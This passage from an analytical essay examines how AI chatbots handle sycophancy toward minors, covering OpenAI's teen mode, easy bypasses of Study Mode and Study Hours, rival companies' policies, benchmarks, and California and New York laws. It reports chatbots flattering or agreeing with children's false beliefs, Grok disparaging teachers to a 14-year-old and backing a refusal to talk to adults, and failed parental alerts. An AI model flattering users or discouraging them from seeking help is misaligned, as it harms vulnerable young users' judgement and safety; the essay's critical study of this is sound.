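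A 14-year-old who asks for x in 3x + 5 = 20 might get a suggestion to work through it, while an adult would get 5. OpenAI supports this with general research on learning, and says its own early evaluation of tools like Study Mode showed promising gains for students. That fits the Turkish experiment, in which hints prevented the harm that ready answers caused. This evidence doesn't explain why a 35-year-old in an evening class shouldn't get the same suggestion.

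Teenagers can easily avoid the tutoring. Common Sense Media found a "Show me the answer" option that skips it, and testers could leave Study Hours by deleting the prefix "@study" from their message. In Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), Tom Siegel, who runs the institute that did the testing, calls Study Mode and the parental controls easy to bypass. Torney and Radesky had earlier objected that some of these tools let the learner choose between an answer and a lesson.

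I think these are two separate faults, and the answer button is the less serious one. A pupil who is stuck after three tries needs to see the answer, and a 17-year-old checking 30 answers the night before an exam may not need a lesson on each. The problem is that pupils can press the button before trying anything. ChatGPT could ask for one attempt first, even a bad one, and then show the answer and where the attempt went wrong.

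The gap in Study Hours is harder to defend. If a mother sets them for seven to nine in the evening, ChatGPT lets her 13-year-old override her decision by deleting six characters. A company may reasonably think that older teenagers should be free to do this, but then it should tell the mother that she is only setting a default.

How much the exits matter depends on who uses them. In the example based on the Turkish experiment, pupils with a plain chatbot scored about 50 on the later test, and those with hints about 60. If a fraction *b* of pupils always take the answer, the class average is

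60 − 10*b*

The class averages 58 when *b* is 0.2 but 52 when *b* is 0.8, so most of the benefit is lost. These averages are probably too high, because the pupils who press the button are likely to be those who most needed the practice. OpenAI could report how often teenagers press it, and parents would learn more from that than from a description of the feature.

Withholding answers in one product also does little if another gives them. Torney and Radesky point out that a stuck pupil can log out of ChatGPT. The pupil can also type the question into Google, where an AI-written answer may appear above the links. In July 2026 Common Sense Media rated those search features an unacceptable risk and said they were not safe, reliable or accurate enough to be children's default way of getting answers.

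The teaching also has to be right. One of the learning visualizations in OpenAI's launch material showed the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. Doubling the absolute temperature of a fixed amount of gas at constant volume, for example, should double its pressure. Torney and Radesky noticed that when the sliders were moved, the quantities didn't affect one another as the law requires. A 15-year-old meeting the law for the first time would probably learn this mistake, which a physics teacher would quickly spot.

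### The warmth setting

Teenagers can choose how friendly, warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. Torney and Radesky found these settings on a teen account with parental controls switched on. OpenAI says customization should make ChatGPT feel personal without blurring the line between a tool and a relationship. Torney and Radesky think the settings may conflict with the ban on encouraging dependence, because a warm tone that teenagers have adjusted to their taste can affect them regardless of what the replies disclose about the model.

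The two are compatible on paper, since a reply like "That sounds like a rotten evening" is warm without claiming feelings. But there are some reasons to worry. Most of the young participants in Kim and colleagues' study preferred the friend-like chatbot, and the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm made more mistakes. A style setting may change a model much less than training does, so OpenAI would have to test whether ChatGPT agrees with more false beliefs at its warmest setting than at its coolest. The test would be easy to run and just as useful for adults, who have similar settings.

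In practice, Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it like a person. That doesn't necessarily mean it also agreed with them more, since a friend might disagree with a teenager by saying "come on, they don't hate you".

OpenAI seems to have cut back on the follow-up questions that chatbots use to keep people talking. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, says that teen mode largely dropped them but kept other invitations to stay, even in crisis conversations. The change is welcome, but some questions also challenge the user. "When did one of them last message you first?" may change a 14-year-old's mind, while "Want me to tell you more about friendship?" keeps them on the screen. A developer who trained the model to end fewer replies with a question would reduce both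 kinds.

### Referrals and alerts

In higher-risk conversations, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to offer safer alternatives and encourage teenagers to find help offline. If the danger is immediate, it should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model it released that September, lists parents, teachers, counsellors and others the teenager trusts among the people ChatGPT may suggest. It could therefore direct a 13-year-old who can't go to their father to someone else.

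A quarrel over an unanswered message involves no obvious danger, so these rules let ChatGPT talk it through with the 14-year-old. ChatGPT might add "you could ask the one you trust most", in line with the commitment to encourage offline relationships. Strict supporters of handing over would give it much less latitude.

OpenAI lets parents link their account to a teenager's and notifies them in a limited set of high-risk situations, which it extended to eating disorders in August. Common Sense Media tested this with more than a dozen new linked accounts, on which testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. None of these accounts produced an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects.

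Thirteen accounts is a small sample, but it is enough to rule out a system that usually works on new accounts. If the system sent alerts for one such account in five, the chance of 13 in a row producing none would be only about one in 18. This assumes the accounts were independent, but a single fault could have blocked the alerts for all of them.

OpenAI says that most of the tests may have begun and ended before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). If so, the missing alerts show a delay in setting up the controls, which would still be worth telling parents about. The same testers also found that ChatGPT failed to suggest help in about a quarter of the replies that called for it, and a setup delay does much less to explain that.

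Waiting for a history to build up could also be deliberate, since it would reduce false alarms. But it would miss a 15-year-old who opens an account during a crisis. OpenAI's European blueprint calls for notifying parents with linked accounts by default if their teenager expresses suicidal intent, and it mentions no waiting period.

### Six other companies

None of the other large developers seems to have published a rule that makes its assistant disagree more, or less, with minors. They differ mainly in whom they let in and what they let them talk about:

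| Company | Who can use it | What changes for minors |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini) | Teenagers, and under-13s whose parents set it up | Content filters, advice on checking answers |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Adults only, though other companies' products may serve minors | Account closed if the user proves to be a minor |
| Meta (Meta AI) | 13 and over | Some subjects closed, with referral to expert help |
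| Character.AI | 13 and over | No open-ended chat |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Includes students of 13 and over, through their schools | School administrators control access |
| xAI (Grok) | 13 and over, with a parent's permission under 18 | A "Kids Mode" with content filters |

Google has come closest to a rule about candour. When it opened its chatbot, then called Bard, to teenagers in November 2023, it said the chatbot would automatically check its answer against the web the first time a teenager asked a factual question, to get them used to verifying answers. This gives teenagers a way to disagree with the assistant rather than making the assistant disagree more with them. That may be more useful, but a web search can't settle personal questions, such as whether a teenager's friends hate them.

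In 2025 Google began offering Gemini to children under 13 through Family Link, its system for parents to manage a child's account. It warned parents that Gemini makes mistakes and advised them to explain to their children that it isn't a person, which leaves parents to do much of the work of teaching children to doubt it. Gemini's Guided Learning mode, released that August, takes users through a problem step by step much as Study Mode does, but users have to choose it. In September 2025 Common Sense Media rated the under-13 and teenage versions high risk, judging both to be the adult product with some safety features added. If that is still true, a 9-year-old also gets the adult version's tendency to agree with users.

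Anthropic avoids the problem by requiring users of its Claude app to be at least 18. If someone says in a conversation that they are younger, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and Anthropic closes accounts that it confirms belong to minors. It has also been working on detecting less direct signs of age. Other companies may build products for minors on Claude if they add safeguards, such as age checks, content filters and monitoring, and tell users that they are dealing with AI.

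A 16-year-old who uses Claude anyway has a strong reason to lie if it asks their age, because they could lose their account by answering honestly. In March 2026, Common Sense Media gave Claude a moderate rating, the mildest among the individual products in its list of recent assessments, but described it as an assistant for adults that poses some risks for any teenagers who use it.

Anthropic's constitution has Claude adapt to signs that it is talking to a minor, without assuming so on weak evidence. It leaves Claude to judge how much this should change the way it disagrees with a minor.

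Meta has gone furthest in putting subjects off limits to teenagers. After an outcry in August 2025 over internal guidelines that had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors, it said it was training the chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with teenagers, and to direct them to expert resources instead. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. A 14-year-old who tells a chatbot that they are fat and disgusting may therefore get only a referral, which keeps the chatbot from agreeing but also from telling them it isn't true.

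Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025 and replaced it with interactive stories. The assistant now has few chances to agree or disagree with these users, although it can still flatter them through the characters they play.

Microsoft opened Copilot to students aged 13 and over in 2025 through school accounts. This puts the school in charge, and its view of homework may differ from a parent's and will certainly differ from a teenager's.

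xAI's Grok gives the clearest example of what can happen without a working rule. Common Sense Media rated it an unacceptable risk in January 2026. TechCrunch reported one exchange from the tests, in which an account set to age 14 complained about an English teacher. Grok replied that English teachers were the worst and that the education department trained them to deceive pupils. It was in a conspiracy-theory mode at the time, so this isn't how it normally talks, but a 14-year-old's account could use that mode. The testers also found that when they said they didn't want to talk to adults about their mental health, Grok supported them in that. An assistant with no view about referrals would at least have stayed neutral.

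### What the tests measure

OpenAI first published dedicated tests of a model against its under-18 rules in its report on the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6. The next month it applied such tests to GPT-6 Astra in six categories: sexual content, self-harm, eating disorders, gore, emotional reliance, and dangerous or age-restricted goods or activities. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on dangerous or age-restricted goods or activities.

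When OpenAI launched teen mode in August, it was a set of prompts, filters and settings around the same model that adults use. For Astra, OpenAI built new under-18 safety training into post-training, the stage that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned to predict text. Training should make the model follow the rules more consistently, but it also makes it more important to know what else changed, because a model that has learned to be gentler with minors about food might become gentler about everything.

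The six categories wouldn't reveal that. Emotional reliance is the closest to sycophancy, but a reply can pass if it encourages the teenager to go back to their friends, even if it also agrees that those friends hate them. OpenAI took many of the prompts from difficult real conversations, so, as it acknowledges, the scores don't show how often the assistant fails in ordinary use. It also ran the tests with its protections for teenagers turned on, and reported no scores for the same prompts from adults.

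Common Sense Media's October assessment was better designed to show what the mode changes. Its testers sent a full set of prompts from teen accounts in July and early August, then sent the same prompts from the same kinds of accounts after the launch, more than 4,000 in all. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but some other protections failed, and some got worse. On three of the five severe harms that the testers treat as red lines, ChatGPT scored below the 95% they require.

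OpenAI was also updating its models around then, so some differences between the two rounds may not be due to teen mode. Both rounds used teen accounts, so they compare older and newer versions of ChatGPT for teenagers, not how it treats teenagers and adults. Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates, and it advised on the policies for developers. Any bias from these ties would probably have led to a more favorable verdict than the one it gave.

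Meta's contractors reportedly set up fake teen accounts to try risky prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI (Ticong, 2026, *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*).

Academic benchmarks have the same focus on dangerous content. The three best known all date from 2025:

- *MinorBench*, by Khoo, Chua and Shong, has 299 prompts on subjects such as drugs, sex, self-harm and hateful language. The researchers tried them on six models with four different sets of instructions, some of which said that the user was a child, and counted refusals.
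- *Safe-Child-LLM* comes from a group that includes Jiao, Murali and Afroogh, who proposed the Stoic Architecture. It has 200 hostile prompts, divided between ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17, and people graded the refusals from 0 to 5. The models included versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Grok.
- *SproutBench* covers ages 0 to 6, 7 to 12 and 13 to 18 with 1,283 prompts, which its developers ran on 47 models. It includes emotional dependency as well as privacy and dangerous imitation.

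MinorBench comes closest to isolating the effect of age because it keeps the prompt the same and changes what the model is told about the audience. But it measures how often models refuse, which is the wrong measure when a user says that nobody likes them. The other two use different prompts for different ages, so a model may do worse on the prompts for teenagers just because those prompts are harder. All three tested models that companies have since replaced, so their scores are weak evidence about the assistants teenagers use today.

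Short tests can also make an assistant look better than it is. Common Sense Media (2025) tested chatbots on teenage mental health support and found that they often handled a single clear message well but did much worse in longer conversations. This is unsurprising, because even a small chance of giving way adds up when a user keeps pushing back. It is not unusual for a 14-year-old to write "no, they really do hate me" ten times in an evening. If an assistant keeps to its view 95% of the time at each push, it will have given way in about 40% of such conversations by the tenth.

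### A test of age and agreement

No published test seems to change only the user's stated age and then count how often the assistant agrees with a false belief. So nobody outside the companies can say whether ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok is more sycophantic with a 14-year-old or a 40-year-old. Saying "I'm 14" might make an assistant agree more, since models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests did so when they had a short description of the user.

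For the test, researchers would write 500 messages that each contain a false belief a person of any age might hold, and send each one twice, once from a user who says they are 14 and once from a user who says they are 40. Suppose the assistant agrees with both users on 125 messages, with only the 14-year-old on 50, with only the 40-year-old on 25, and with neither on 300. It would then have agreed with the teenager 35% of the time and with the adult 30%. If age made no difference, the 75 messages where the replies differed should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 25 would occur less than 1% of the time.

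The researchers would need true beliefs as well. Suppose an assistant agrees with adults about 90% of their true worries and 30% of their false ones. Its developer wants it to challenge minors more, and the training simply halves its agreement with them, to 45% and 15%. On false beliefs alone this looks like a great success. But the assistant now contradicts 55% of the teenagers who are right. Its "no" has also become much less informative. An adult who was 50% sure of a worry should drop to about 13% on hearing "no", while a teenager should drop only to 39%:

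0.55 / (0.55 + 0.85) ≈ 0.39

The assistant's "yes" is no stronger evidence than before, and should bring either user's confidence to 75%. The assistant would challenge a teenager more but be less candid with them.

The tests should give the user's age in two ways, in a message ("I'm 14") and through an account registered to a 14-year-old, since an assistant may treat the two differently. They should run in the consumer apps that teenagers use and include a few rounds of the user pushing back. OpenAI, Google and Meta could do all this on their own systems in a few days. OpenAI already publishes under-18 scores with each major model and could add agreement with false beliefs as the seventh category, with the adult score beside it.

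## What the law says about flattery and minors

Legislators have also tried to control how readily chatbots agree with minors. California legislators began with a rule about accuracy and ended with one about flattery. Flattery is easier to recognise, but a rule against it covers less of the problem. The statutes use "child" for anyone under 18, so the word includes teenagers in quotations from them.

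### A rule about accuracy

AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, passed the California legislature in September 2025. It would have stopped companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms. One was excessive sycophancy, which *Governor's Veto* (Tosney, 2025) defines as prioritising validation of the user's "beliefs, preferences, or desires over factual accuracy or the child's safety". The bill also covered general assistants if they simulated a lasting human-like relationship.

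A chatbot that tells a 14-year-old "you're right, they clearly hate you" about the unanswered message fits that definition well, because it validates a belief that the evidence doesn't support.

A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected that the test was highly subjective and that on many topics nobody can determine what is accurate. Its examples were a 7-year-old asking ChatGPT if Santa is real and a child asking whether their sick parent will die. The coalition asked if the model should "coldly provide a factually accurate response" to the second child.

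The Santa example is good because a "yes" would put a child's belief above the facts, yet few parents would want the law to punish that answer. The other example is much weaker. An assistant doesn't know the parent's prognosis, and the bill didn't stop it from saying so kindly and suggesting that the child ask the other parent or a doctor. When the truth about a topic is unclear, an assistant can say so, as it should about the friends.

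The bill's bigger problem was the word "capable". Suppose an assistant puts a minor's beliefs above the facts in only one reply in 100,000. If a million minors each get ten replies a day, that is still 100 such replies a day, and the company could hardly call them unforeseeable. So the safest way to comply would have been to exclude minors.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill for roughly that reason. He wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally amount to a total ban for minors, who need to learn to use AI safely and evaluate its output critically. He didn't criticise the clause on validation. The legislature never overrode the veto and, according to CalMatters' *AB 1064* (2025), dropped the matter in January 2026.

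Newsom had recently signed a milder bill, SB 243, which took effect that month. It requires companies to tell minors that they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. It has no rule about chatbots agreeing with users. Its definition of a companion chatbot, which later legislation reuses, is broad. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that this definition, unlike the one in an earlier New York law, doesn't depend on whether the chatbot remembers users or starts conversations unprompted.

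### From sycophancy to flattery

In 2026 legislators tried again with SB 1119, which they named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The version of 25 June required measures to stop chatbots from giving minors "excessively sycophantic" replies. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains, the bill defined this in two steps:

- A reply was sycophantic if it validated the user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement".
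- It was excessively so if it was likely to have a substantial effect of subverting or impairing the user's "autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice".

The second step borrowed its wording from California's privacy law, which uses it to define "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate users.

This was narrower than AB 1064, partly because it dropped "beliefs" from the list of things a chatbot might validate, and the 14-year-old's "my friends hate me" is a belief. A prosecutor could have argued that the 14-year-old also desired agreement, since they asked for it, but that stretches the text.

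Validation also counted only if engagement was its main purpose or effect. If a company had trained its assistant to please raters and never looked at how long users stayed, the prosecutor would have had to prove that engagement was the main effect. In the Stanford experiments, the AI's agreement made people more willing to use it again and more certain that they were right. The company could have argued that the added certainty was the main effect, using the harm to users' judgement as a defence.

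Business groups disliked the definition for other reasons. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the word "sycophantic" pejorative and the definition subjective, and asked for a ban on specific, identifiable conduct instead. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that the rule was too vague to obey and might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts have not settled how far that protection extends to a chatbot's output. The committee's staff thought the state could restrict an AI operating on its own, but they too suggested clarifying the definition.

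After the June version of the bill, the legislature dropped the ban and both of its definitions, as the successive versions reproduced by CalMatters (2026) show. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) dates the next amendments to 17 August. Newsom signed the final version on 10 September, and it became Chapter 190 of the Statutes of 2026.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies that admit minors to take reasonable measures to prevent a companion chatbot from using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", encouraging a minor to rely on it for emotional support, or claiming to understand them because of a special relationship. The phrase about autonomy remains in a definition of dark patterns, but the law now bans those only in the design of required features and controls, such as a menu that hides the parental settings. The phrase no longer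 applies to what the chatbot says.

The version of 17 August added two other rules, which the amendments of 28 August removed. The first would have barred chatbots from expressing emotional attachment to minors. The second would have stopped minors from entering standing instructions, including personal preferences, without a parent's permission, and might have covered ChatGPT's warmth settings.

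The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* says that the law's rules on harmful outputs build on AB 1064. That is fair for self-harm and emotional dependence, but the law omits AB 1064's rule about factual accuracy. Like OpenAI's rules for teenagers, it restricts what the sycophancy scale calls obsequiousness but not uncritical agreement. It therefore addresses the part of sycophancy that users already dislike and are most likely to notice.

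### Three replies to the unanswered message

The difference between these rules is easiest to see with three replies to the 14-year-old:

- **Agreement:** "You're right, they clearly hate you."
- **Agreement with flattery:** "They hate you because they're jealous. You're the best friend anyone could have, and you'll always have me."
- **Correction with flattery:** "One unanswered message doesn't show that they hate you. You're the most wonderful friend in the world!"

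| | Agreement | Agreement with flattery | Correction with flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1064 (vetoed) | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| SB 1119, June version | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |
| SB 1119 as enacted | No | Yes | Possibly |

A "yes" means the rule treats the reply as something to prevent. No court has interpreted any of this wording, so the entries are only a reading of the text.

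The enacted law may therefore restrict a reply that corrects the false belief, yet allow one that confirms it. The first reply may still be allowed, because one gushing sentence may not be disproportionate when someone is upset, and the law requires only reasonable measures. The law may also cover plain agreement indirectly, because before releasing a new chatbot, a company must assess the risk of severe and foreseeable psychological harm to minors and take reasonable steps to reduce it. A chatbot that kept telling lonely teenagers that everyone hated them could pose that risk, but the harm from a single "they clearly hate you" would rarely be severe enough.

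Companies must also take reasonable measures to keep chatbots from discouraging minors from telling a suitable adult about health or safety concerns, as Grok did when testers said they didn't want to talk to adults. The chatbot mustn't try to diagnose or treat a minor unless it is a regulated medical device. The Chamber of Commerce coalition complained that an earlier version of this clause didn't separate harmful conduct from ordinary, well-meant replies. Telling the 16-year-old with epilepsy that stopping the tablets suddenly can cause seizures is probably information, not treatment. A cautious company might still replace it with "ask your doctor", which is less helpful at eleven at night, when a doctor is hard to reach.

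If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the law requires it to notify a parent whose account is linked or give the minor a direct connection to a crisis line. The company must not rely on notifying the parent if that would risk serious harm to the minor.

### Find out the user's age or protect everyone

Adam's Law lets every company that runs a companion chatbot in California choose between determining each user's age and giving everyone the protections for minors. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, contrast this with many other states' laws, which protect minors only once the company knows, or has reason to know, that they are minors.

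In an app, the company will mostly rely on the age range the phone passes on. Another California law requires the phone to give this range as one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. When the phone can't supply a bracket, as often happens in a web browser, the company must reasonably determine that the user isn't a minor. Under the attorney general's proposed regulations, just asking for a birthday wouldn't be enough.

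A company that chose the second option would have to curb flattery for adults too, as people who want one standard for all ages would like. But it would also have to give adults the default settings for minors, which switch off notifications and memory of past conversations, and limit chatting to an hour at a time and two hours a day. The company could lift these settings only for users it knew were adults. Most companies will probably prefer to determine ages, and will then be free to flatter the adults. If the legislature had applied the flattery rule to everyone and kept the time limits for minors, nobody would have needed an age check to be protected from flattery.

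The law makes little use of the age brackets. Its rule on flattery is the same for a 6-year-old and a 17-year-old. The June version would have made companies assess how risks differ by age group and stage of development, but that requirement was also removed in August. The only remaining dividing line is at age 16. Parents must be able to block access for anyone younger, and the rules on stored conversations are slightly looser for 16- and 17-year-olds.

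A company that keeps minors out must still determine users' ages and publish how it does so, but the rules on flattery and defaults don't apply to it. That would suit Anthropic, whose Claude app is already for adults only.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its rules on flattery, defaults and crises don't start until 1 July. It also deletes SB 243's special rules for minors, apparently without the same delay. If the text is read literally, the reminders every three hours to take a break will lapse six months before anything replaces them.

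Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected minor for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so negligently flattering 10,000 minors could cost a company $50 million. Minors can also sue, but a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress. A 14-year-old who drifted away from two friends after weeks of flattery would probably struggle to prove serious distress, or that the chatbot caused it. Independent audits begin by 2029 for existing chatbots, and companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032.

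### New York's stricter ban

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a tougher law on 28 October 2026 that takes effect on 1 January. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the law prohibits a dozen kinds of "unsafe" feature in companion chatbots' conversations with minors. In the text the legislature passed, one of these is generating replies that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user" (New York State Senate, *S. 9051--B*, 2026).

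The law firm Fox Rothschild notes that existing state laws on AI companions require "reasonable measures" against risks such as excessive praise, whereas New York's bill bans certain features outright. The bill doesn't define flattery or sycophancy, or require either to be excessive. If "sycophancy" means what researchers mean by it, the ban covers all three sample replies, including the plain agreement that California's law doesn't cover. It might also cover a tutor that says "great question!" to everyone. The state attorney general can issue regulations to clarify such cases, and can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

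Two of the other bans could make it harder for an assistant to disagree well. One covers replies framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, so a cautious company might delete "I don't think" from the sample replies to the 9-year-old and the 17-year-old. This would do little harm when the evidence is clear, because "One unanswered message doesn't show that" makes the same point without claiming an opinion. It would do more harm when the assistant is unsure, because "I think" is a simple way to tell an 8-year-old that the assistant might be wrong.

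The other ban stops a chatbot from using personal matters that a minor disclosed more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. If the 7-year-old who thinks nobody at school likes them mentioned the birthday invitation a day earlier, the assistant can't bring it up. California's default settings would have much the same effect until a parent changed them. But memory can also make an assistant more agreeable, as a short profile of the user did in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests. Nobody seems to have tested whether memory does more to help an assistant challenge young users or to make it agree with them.

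New York also requires companies to determine that users are adults before offering them the banned features, and a user's claim to be 18 isn't enough. LaCasse adds in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must provide several ways to establish age, including at least one that doesn't need a government ID.

### A warning about users of every age

State attorneys general have treated sycophancy as a danger to everyone. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. According to Reuters' *Big Tech warned over AI 'delusional' outputs by US attorneys general* (2025), they warned that chatbots had encouraged delusions, putting both children and adults at risk, and that this might already break state laws. Pennsylvania, Massachusetts, West Virginia and New Jersey led the effort, Inside Investigator reports.

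The passages quoted by the Assembly committee describe sycophantic outputs as dark patterns that impair people's autonomy. Their examples of harm include validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive action, any of which could happen to an adult. The June version of SB 1119 relied on the same idea but applied it only to minors.

Most of their 16 requests don't mention age. They wanted companies to test models for harmful sycophancy before release, recall products they couldn't fix, and notify users who had been exposed. They also wanted the people who rate replies to be trained on sycophancy, which addresses one of its causes. They did ask companies to tailor conversations to users' ages, but only so that young children wouldn't see as much violent and sexual material as adults. They didn't ask for chatbots to disagree with teenagers more than with adults.

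The letter also lists harms to minors that parents had reported, including chatbots telling children that they had no friends, or that the only people who came to their birthday party did so to mock them. A rule against stating guesses about other people as facts would have stopped these chatbots, but a rule against agreeing with users might not have, because the chatbots may have introduced the idea themselves.

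A letter can't create new duties, but states can sue under existing consumer protection laws. Levy reports that eight states did so in October 2026, accusing OpenAI of hurting children and deceiving adults. If they win on the deception claim, companies will have a legal reason to be more candid with users of every age.

### Other places

Most rules elsewhere concern age checks, dependence or dangerous content. Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, as Eichen and Leong explain. The proposed GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors, making a rule about how a companion should disagree with them unnecessary.

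The European Union's AI Act comes closer. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, if this materially distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Like California's June definition, the ban depends on the effect on the user, but it doesn't require engagement to be the motive. A chatbot that led a 13-year-old to cut off all their friends might conceivably fall under the ban, though one bad reply almost certainly wouldn't.

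Draft rules that China's internet regulator issued in December 2025 focus on dependence on AI. They would bar human-like AI services from aiming to replace users' social lives and require a guardian's consent before a service offers emotional companionship to a minor. Britain's Online Safety Act and Australia's industry codes deal mainly with harmful content, such as material that promotes suicide or eating disorders.
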